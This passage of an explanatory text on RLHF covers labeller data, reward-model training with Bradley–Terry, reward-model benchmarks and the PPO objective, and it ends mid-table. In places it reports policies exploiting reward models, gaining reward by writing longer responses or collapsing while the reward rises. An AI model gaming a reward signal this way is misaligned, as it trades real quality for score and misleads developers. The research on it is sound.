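OpenAI found its about 40 labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. It also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech, because it could not legally select people by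 demographic group.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the labellers as mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Keeping the team of labellers small made it easier to talk to them, but the researchers acknowledge that the labellers did not represent the people who would use the models.

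The data also reflected the preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI selected these customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees. Labellers could not see where customers would use a response.

Newer datasets draw on more people and more expertise. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains about 40,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues required labellers to have relevant degrees for scientific prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Labellers could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

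Human comparisons are expensive to collect. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a larger share of the early batches discarded for poor quality. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on comparisons for Llama 2, which would be $5 to $6 per comparison.

Language models can reduce the work for human labellers. For image tasks, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using a model to insert subtle but meaningful errors into good responses, such as a changed object or a wrong calculation. Each edited response then served as the worse one in a pair, so no labeller had to choose. This method works only for faults that developers know how to create deliberately. Lambert wrote in 2026 that academic studies find model-generated preference data about as good as human data, but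 that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

### What agreement says about accuracy

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Held-out labellers, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This disagreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that a labeller preferred.

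Suppose each labeller independently picks the more popular response with probability p on every pair. Two labellers agree if both pick it or neither does, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.726 when p is 0.836. A perfect reward model, which always gave the higher score to the more popular response, would then match a single labeller's choice 83.6% of the time.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers this ceiling. In the most extreme case, labellers would be unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54.8%. They would still agree 72.6% of the time, but a perfect reward model would also score 72.6%, because it could do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. The ceiling for InstructGPT's reward model therefore lies between 72.6% and 83.6%, if ties are ignored.

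In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched the choices of labellers whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Another labeller would not have done much better. Accuracy also depends heavily on how difficult the comparison is. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, its helpfulness reward model matched the labeller's choice 80.7% of the time when the labeller had called one response significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure.

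Having several labellers compare each pair would show which pairs are hard to judge, but OpenAI usually paid for only one. Wang and colleagues used three to five per pair, kept the three judgements closest together, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining judgements had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting counts large disagreements more than small ones.

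Part of that agreement comes from filtering out judgements that disagreed with the others. For the previous dataset, HelpSteer2, the preferences kept after similar filtering have a kappa of 0.878. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, included the judgements that Nvidia had left out and got 0.389. The lower figure comes from separate scores for each response rather than direct comparisons, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

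### Noise or a difference in values

Filtering makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues looked at what labellers disagreed about in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four labellers per pair. They left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Labellers still disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

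The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and classified their causes. Length was a factor in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases. In one case, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the labellers had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word one. Other disagreements were about layout, taste, refusals, or prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, were a factor in 24% and 14% of cases respectively.

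This is good evidence that much of the disagreement is not due to carelessness, but individual labellers are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how individuals scored responses to pairs of similar prompts in two datasets. A typical labeller's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may have been deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

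With one anonymous judgement per pair, developers cannot tell whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ. If 60% of judgements favour response A over response B, everyone might prefer A slightly but choose B by mistake 40% of the time. Or 60% of people might always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. The data would look the same in both cases, but in the second, A would be the wrong choice for 40% of people.

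Standard reward models treat both cases as noise. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between responses when labellers agreed on the better one, and still predicted a difference of 1.34 points when labellers had strong but opposite preferences.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained in the standard way on such mixtures ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. The result applies to any hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity.

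For example, suppose 100 labellers compare a short, a medium and a long response to the same question. Sixty prefer short to medium and medium to long. The other 40 prefer medium to long and long to short. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
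| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the medium response the highest score, although 60 of the 100 labellers like the short one best. The medium response wins because everyone prefers it to the long one. If the developers had never sampled a long response, the short one would have won by 60 to 40. Which responses the developers show people can therefore change which one the reward model favours.

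Pooling can also favour a response that few labellers rank first. Suppose 45 labellers prefer short, then medium, then long responses, another 45 have the reverse order, and 10 prefer medium, then short, then long. The medium response wins an average of 55% of its comparisons, although only 10 labellers like it best. That may be a sensible compromise on length, but on a moral question the middle option could be evasive.

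The method also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information leaves 80 users one unit worse off each and the other 20 users 20 units better off each. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 320 units, yet users prefer answers that omit it by 80 to 20. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because catering to the most extreme views could be dangerous.

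Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the table's example, the 60 who like the short response could falsely rank medium last. The short response would then win with 60%, ahead of long with 50% and medium with 40%.

Ordinary noise does much less harm. If random errors affect all responses in the same way, the reward model still ranks the responses by average benefit. The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and generalise from other prompts, so they may only approximate a Borda count.

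### Ways to handle disagreement

When developers know which standard produced each comparison, they can train separate reward models, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing standards with Anthropic's public dataset, in which labellers judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response, a reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

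If nobody recorded the standard annotators used, a reward model can predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses by the bottom of this range, which cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not test assistants trained against these reward models.

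Another option is to learn what different groups want. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes research on personalised rewards and training objectives that take groups into account. In the example above, an assistant that knew its users' tastes could give short responses to the 60 and medium ones to the 40. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest models that adapt to particular groups, but point out that someone must still choose the groups and that a response can affect people outside them. Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to use. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed over the safety of mental-health responses because of their different professional frameworks, not demographic differences.

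Developers can also settle disputed questions in writing before anyone labels a response. They might decide that the model should ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous, or refuse if any users believe it should. This makes labels more consistent and lets outsiders see the rules, but it gives the decision to whoever writes them. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, though Lambert notes that people outside the company do not know how the document affects the instructions given to labellers. Developers can also give a language model written principles and have it make the comparisons instead of people.

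## Stage two: training the reward model

A comparison shows which of two responses a labeller preferred, but stage three needs a separate score for each response. Developers train the reward model to produce scores that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, using a formula that calculates the probability of each choice from the scores.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has a strength of 3 and B has 1, A wins 75% of the time. A neural network can output negative numbers too, so the reward model's score r is the logarithm of the strength:

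P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves only the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1.

The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose response A scores 1.3 and response B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.9, so the model gives A a probability of 0.71 of being chosen. The loss is 0.34 if the labeller chose A and 1.24 if the labeller chose B. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

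The loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down by equal amounts. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.29 if the labeller chose A and 0.71 if the labeller chose B. An unexpected choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one. If labellers choose A 71% of the time, the pushes from A choices and B choices cancel out on average, and the gap stays at 0.9. If they always choose A, more training keeps widening the gap.

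Adding 10 to both scores would leave the gap, the prediction and the loss unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that comparisons can only reveal differences between scores. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the scores would fit the data equally well if every response to one prompt scored 10 points higher and every response to another scored 10 points lower. If a poem scores 2 and an answer about tax scores 1, the comparisons alone do not show that the poem is the better response.

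Developers can therefore set the zero point wherever they like. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning began. A positive score then meant that a response scored higher than the average demonstration. Changing the scale of the scores, by contrast, changes the model's predictions. Doubling the scores in the example would widen the gap to 1.8 and raise the predicted probability from 71% to 86%.

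### Building and training the network

The reward model's new last layer computes the score from the network's internal state, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results. Developers often use the state at the final token, when the network has processed the whole response. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the state has 4,096 numbers.

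If developers trained only these weights, the task would be logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' internal states. In practice, they usually train the rest of the network too, which lets the internal states change to reflect what labellers prefer.

In Ouyang and colleagues' general description, the reward model starts from an SFT model, but their final one started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of questions and answers. They attribute this to the project's history and report similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model.

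When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs from the labellers' rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight separate times. The model could learn to recognise individual responses instead of the features that made them better.

The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. The network processes each of the nine responses once, instead of once for each of the eight pairs it appears in, and the program computes the loss for all 36 pairs from those nine scores. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved substantially, and training took less computation. The loss is an average over the prompt's pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking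 of four. Each update used 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one epoch because the validation loss clearly worsened with more. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Training for one epoch later became the usual practice, but it isn't always best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models with different settings, and eight of the 18 best were trained for two epochs. Some models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in reinforcement learning.

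InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to score responses from policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which mattered because the reward model also initialised the network that estimates expected reward in stage three. Using 175 billion parameters for both of these networks would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO, and in early experiments the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally good policies. Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to measure the effect of policy size.

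Later evidence favours larger reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of Nvidia models, reports training a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of responses to difficult prompts. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but results on code differed by less than 1%. With the smaller reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer responses.

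### Accuracy on new labellers

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had left out each group once, using three random starting points each time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate for labellers in the training data and 69.6% accurate for the others.

A fall of only 2.8 points suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences that the groups shared. All five groups came from the team that OpenAI had selected and instructed, so the test could not show how well the models would predict the wider public's preferences.

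### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality, that their preferences never form a cycle, and that the chance of an unexpected choice depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Real comparisons can violate each of these assumptions.

Labellers do not share one scale, since many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined came from differences in taste. Suppose half the labellers see a gap of 3 between two responses and choose the better one 95% of the time, while the other half see no difference and choose at random. Together they choose it 73% of the time, so the reward model fits a gap of 0.98, which matches neither group and is smaller than the average of their gaps, 1.5. If the two groups instead had equally strong but opposite preferences, the fitted gap would be 0, and the policy would gain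 no reward for satisfying either.

Pooling different labellers' preferences can also create cycles. Three labellers might rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majority preferences. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward does not favour any of them.

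Cycles are probably a small problem for InstructGPT's data, because OpenAI usually had one labeller rank the responses to a prompt, and a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. Conflicts could still arise between labellers who ranked similar responses to similar prompts. Even without a cycle, scores may fit badly, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 71% of the time and B beats C 71% of the time, a model that matches both rates must predict that A beats C 86% of the time. If labellers choose A over C only 75% of the time, at least one of the three predictions will be wrong.

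The assumption about noise is also unlikely to hold, because some responses are harder to check than others. Suppose labellers choose a correct short answer over an incorrect one 95% of the time, but choose a correct proof over a flawed one only 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is 2.94 for the short answers and 0.41 for the proofs, although each pair contains one right response and one wrong one. In stage three, the policy would gain about seven times as much reward for correcting the short answer as for correcting the proof. Labellers also share some errors, such as favouring longer responses regardless of content. These errors do not average out, so the reward model learns them as preferences.

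### Benchmarks for reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons that were not in its training data. The first widely used benchmark for reward models was *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model is correct if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing is right half the time. As reward models improved, the benchmark became a poor way to compare the best of them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

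Malik and colleagues designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder than the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished and come from people's real conversations with chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter "u".

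A sixth category contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the differences among the correct answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train the policy to answer "red" every time.

Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. The best reward model in the 2025 results, from the Skywork series, had only 8 billion parameters and averaged 84.1%. It was correct on 98.4% of the items about staying on topic but only 66.3% of those with precise instructions. Models have since scored higher on an easier version. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, split the items into pairs and left out the questions with several good answers. General-purpose models from 2025, including GPT-5 and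 Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the better response more than 90% of the time.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in best-of-N sampling. In this method, which involves no training, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt from public tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills, and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The models' *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

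The benchmark was much less useful for predicting PPO results. The team used PPO to train the same SFT model, Tülu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Suitable reward models raised that average to about the same level, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. That level was close to the 60.3 reached by a version trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model. A low benchmark score could warn of a poor reward model, but above a certain level a higher score brought little benefit.

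Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results. This happened when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the training recipe of a successful reward model on their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one. They found that scores on other benchmarks also predicted results well for best-of-N sampling but poorly for PPO.

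Newer benchmarks are designed to improve these predictions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures whether a reward model can follow the preferences of individual users, which a single scale for everyone cannot represent. It reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO than those of other benchmarks do.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

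A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The further a response's score is above the average for its prompt, the more training raises that response's probability. Suppose a policy produces a poor, a fair and a good response with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is correct, but the good response is only 0.01 above the average. Another scores them 0.1, 0.0 and 0.8. It ranks the poor response above the fair one, but the good response is 0.5 above the average, so its probability rises much faster.

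In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this spread as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. They proved that when the variance is low, the average reward rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

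They also proved that, for a simplified policy in which each response has its own adjustable probability, training against a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long. Training against an almost completely inaccurate one can be faster if it gives a very high score to one good response the policy already produces.

If a reward model's scores are too close together everywhere, multiplying them by a constant can fix the problem, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling does not help when a reward model mainly separates responses that the policy almost never produces. For example, a reward model might give very low scores to insults and gibberish and nearly identical scores to all the sensible responses. The same reward model can therefore work well for a weak policy and poorly for a strong one.

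In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true human preferences. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Training against this model improved the policy significantly more slowly than training against reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM's original scores.

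After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a teacher deliberately built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters, especially over longer training. The policies trained against imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could eventually fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best of the four also differed between policies.

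These results help explain why benchmarks predict performance in best-of-N sampling better than in PPO. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPO also needs the scores to vary enough across the policy's own responses, which a benchmark built from other models' responses cannot measure.

The spread of scores can also shrink during training, as the policy's responses become more alike. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a group of responses late in training. Their method gives the reward model access to the policy's internal state and updates its scoring layer after each round. On a test of chat responses, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The updates use no new human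 judgements. They treat the highest-scoring response in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one, so they can widen the gap between the two but have no outside information to correct the order if it is wrong.

### Errors that do no harm

Standard accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally bad, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an error's effect depends on the policy. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces makes little difference. A wrong score that is still below the policy's average also makes little difference, because training was going to make that response less probable anyway. The exception is when the response is in fact the best one.

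Some reward model errors can help training. At the start of training, the policy update reinforces a response roughly in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose a policy's average score is 0.2. A mediocre response scores 0.5 and has a probability of 0.3, while the best response scores 1 and has a probability of 0.01. The product is 0.09 for the mediocre response and 0.008 for the best one, so training at first mostly reinforces the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can stay stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response at 0.1, the average would fall to 0.08 and the products would be 0.006 and 0.009, so training would reinforce the best response more.

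The researchers used this analysis to design a new measure of accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again using another reward model in place of human preferences. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was a worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used for training. Developers therefore still have no reliable way to judge a reward model without training a policy against it and testing the result.

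### Reward models that write a judgement first

A single score does not show why one response ranked above another. A generative reward model keeps the language model's usual output layer and writes an assessment of the responses before judging them. It can check a calculation or compare a response with the instructions step by step. This takes more computation, because the model must generate text for every judgement.

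A model that writes before giving its verdict is not always more accurate than one that outputs only a score. In the 2025 *RewardBench 2* results, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5%, less than the much smaller Skywork model, which outputs a single score. Gemini was better at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but much worse at recognising responses that stayed on topic (80.5% against 98.4%).

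Lai and colleagues found that a generative reward model can be accurate despite poor reasoning. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, with RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily during training with both, but the policy's results on independent tests kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

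A generative reward model can choose the better response for the wrong reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better response offers sympathy and practical advice. The model chose that response, but only because it had a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

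Developers usually train generative reward models by rewarding any verdict that matches the label, regardless of the explanation. Lai and colleagues instead gave a reward only if another model also judged that the explanation matched the reference. The table shows results for reward models based on Qwen3-14B. The last column gives the average score on eight tests for a policy trained against each reward model. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9.

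| Training of the reward model | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the reward model on verdicts alone made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy hardly benefited. Rewarding the reasons as well improved the model's accuracy, its reasons and the policy. Across the reward models tested, the policy's results had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of judgements that had both the right verdict and matching reasons, and 0.37 with accuracy alone.

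Those correlations come from only a few reward models, several of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so a judge with a different but valid reason could lose credit. The collapse with RRM-32B is more direct evidence that benchmark accuracy can miss an important fault, but it is a single comparison between two models.

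### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. For a request to decline an invitation politely in under 100 words, the criteria might be that the response declines, is polite, invents no excuse and stays within the word limit. A language model scores the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into a reward. Developers can read the criteria and see which ones a response failed, which they can't do with a single learned score.

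Reward models that score responses against criteria written in plain language can reach high accuracy. LMUnit, one such model from the company Contextual AI, came second in the 2025 *RewardBench 2* results. It averaged 82.1%, but scored only 54.4% on precise instructions. Its base model has 72 billion parameters, so the result does not show how much of its accuracy came from the criteria.

A rubric can omit something important or include a criterion that does not suit the prompt, and a judge can misapply a good rubric. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares rubric-based methods on *RewardBench 2* and classifies their mistakes by the type of fault in the rubric, with a separate category for mistakes with other causes. It also tests what it calls skills, instructions for the judge that were developed on 500 of the benchmark's items and tested on another 1,263.

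Developers must also decide whether a response that meets only some of the criteria should earn part of the reward. Shang and colleagues tested this with pairs of constraints that a program could check, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with either half the reward for each constraint it met or a reward only for meeting both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When both were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work. But partial credit sometimes succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, and other research has found it useful early in training, when a policy almost never produces a fully correct response.

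## Stage three: optimising the policy against the reward model

In stage three, developers train the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

### The objective

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y for some prompt, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward model's score. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

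The average covers responses that the policy generates, so it changes as the policy changes. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. If β is 0.1, a policy with a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference model must raise the average score by more than 0.5 to achieve a higher objective value than the reference model.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling both β and every score would leave the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward models so that scores for the reference model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

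In their style tasks, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive.

### The exact solution

This objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the policy's average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the objective for one prompt is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

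The score r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), which allows both terms to go into one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) are not probabilities, because they do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The policy has no effect on Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of 0 only when π and π* are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

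Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. The best policy gives A a probability of 73% if β is 1, 88% if β is 0.5, and 99.995% if β is 0.1. If the reference model had given A only 1%, the best policy would raise it to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. The best policy never produces a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

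Calculating π* directly for text is impossible because Z is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks used continuations of only 24 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^113 such continuations, and the reward model would have to score each one. Even if Z were known, generating a response one token at a time would require a similar sum for every possible next token, over all the ways the response could continue from there.

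Sampling from the reference model can approximate π* when the two are close. Ziegler and colleagues drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^(r/β). The method fails at larger distances because the responses that should carry most of the weight are too rare to appear in the sample. The number of samples needed grows roughly as e^KL. This is about 22,000 at 10 nats, the distance Ziegler and colleagues chose for their sentiment task with human labels, and about 5 × 10^21 at 50 nats.

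They used this approximation to check how well reinforcement learning did on a small model with a known reward. After 2 million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the best possible for the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The exact solution also poorly predicts the policy that a real run produces. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If one response scored one point above another, which corresponds to labellers choosing it 73% of the time, π* would multiply its relative probability by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. π* would therefore almost always give the top-scoring response. A training run of limited length presumably stops far short of that, so the result depends on the length of the run as well as on β. The formula is still useful in theory, and direct preference optimisation, a later method, rearranges it to learn from comparisons without a separate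 reward model.

### Learning from sampled responses

Since developers cannot calculate the best policy, they improve the current one in small steps, using responses sampled from it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the main family of algorithms from one identity. Let R(y) be the net reward, meaning the score minus the penalty. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the average reward fastest, is:

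gradient of Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ π(y) × R(y) × gradient of log π(y)

R also contains the policy's own probability, but the extra term this creates averages to zero. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it from a sample. Each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, scaled by its net reward.

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If two sampled responses have net rewards of 5 and 6, both become more probable by nearly the same amount, and the better one gains its advantage only slowly over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 5.5 changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.5, so training immediately makes the first response less probable and the second more probable. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average estimate, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so any changes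 in them sum to 0.

The best baseline is close to the reward the policy would normally get at that point. The advantage is the actual reward minus this expected reward, which PPO estimates with a fourth network, the value model.

PPO also gives each token its own weight. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the gradient of its log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. A token cannot affect penalties incurred before it, so its weight counts only the rewards from that token onwards.

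### One iteration of PPO

Each iteration begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a response to each, and the program stores the policy's probability for each token it generated. The reward model assigns each complete response a single score, which counts as a reward for the last token.

The reference model then computes its own probability for each token in the same responses. For each token, the program subtracts the logarithm of the reference model's probability from the logarithm of the policy's, multiplies the difference by β and subtracts the result from the reward. The differences in a response add up to the log ratio for the whole response, and the average of that sum over many responses is the KL divergence. If the policy gave a token a lower probability than the reference model did, the difference is negative, and subtracting it slightly raises the reward.

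The table follows a response of three tokens, with a score of 1.2 and a β of 0.1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
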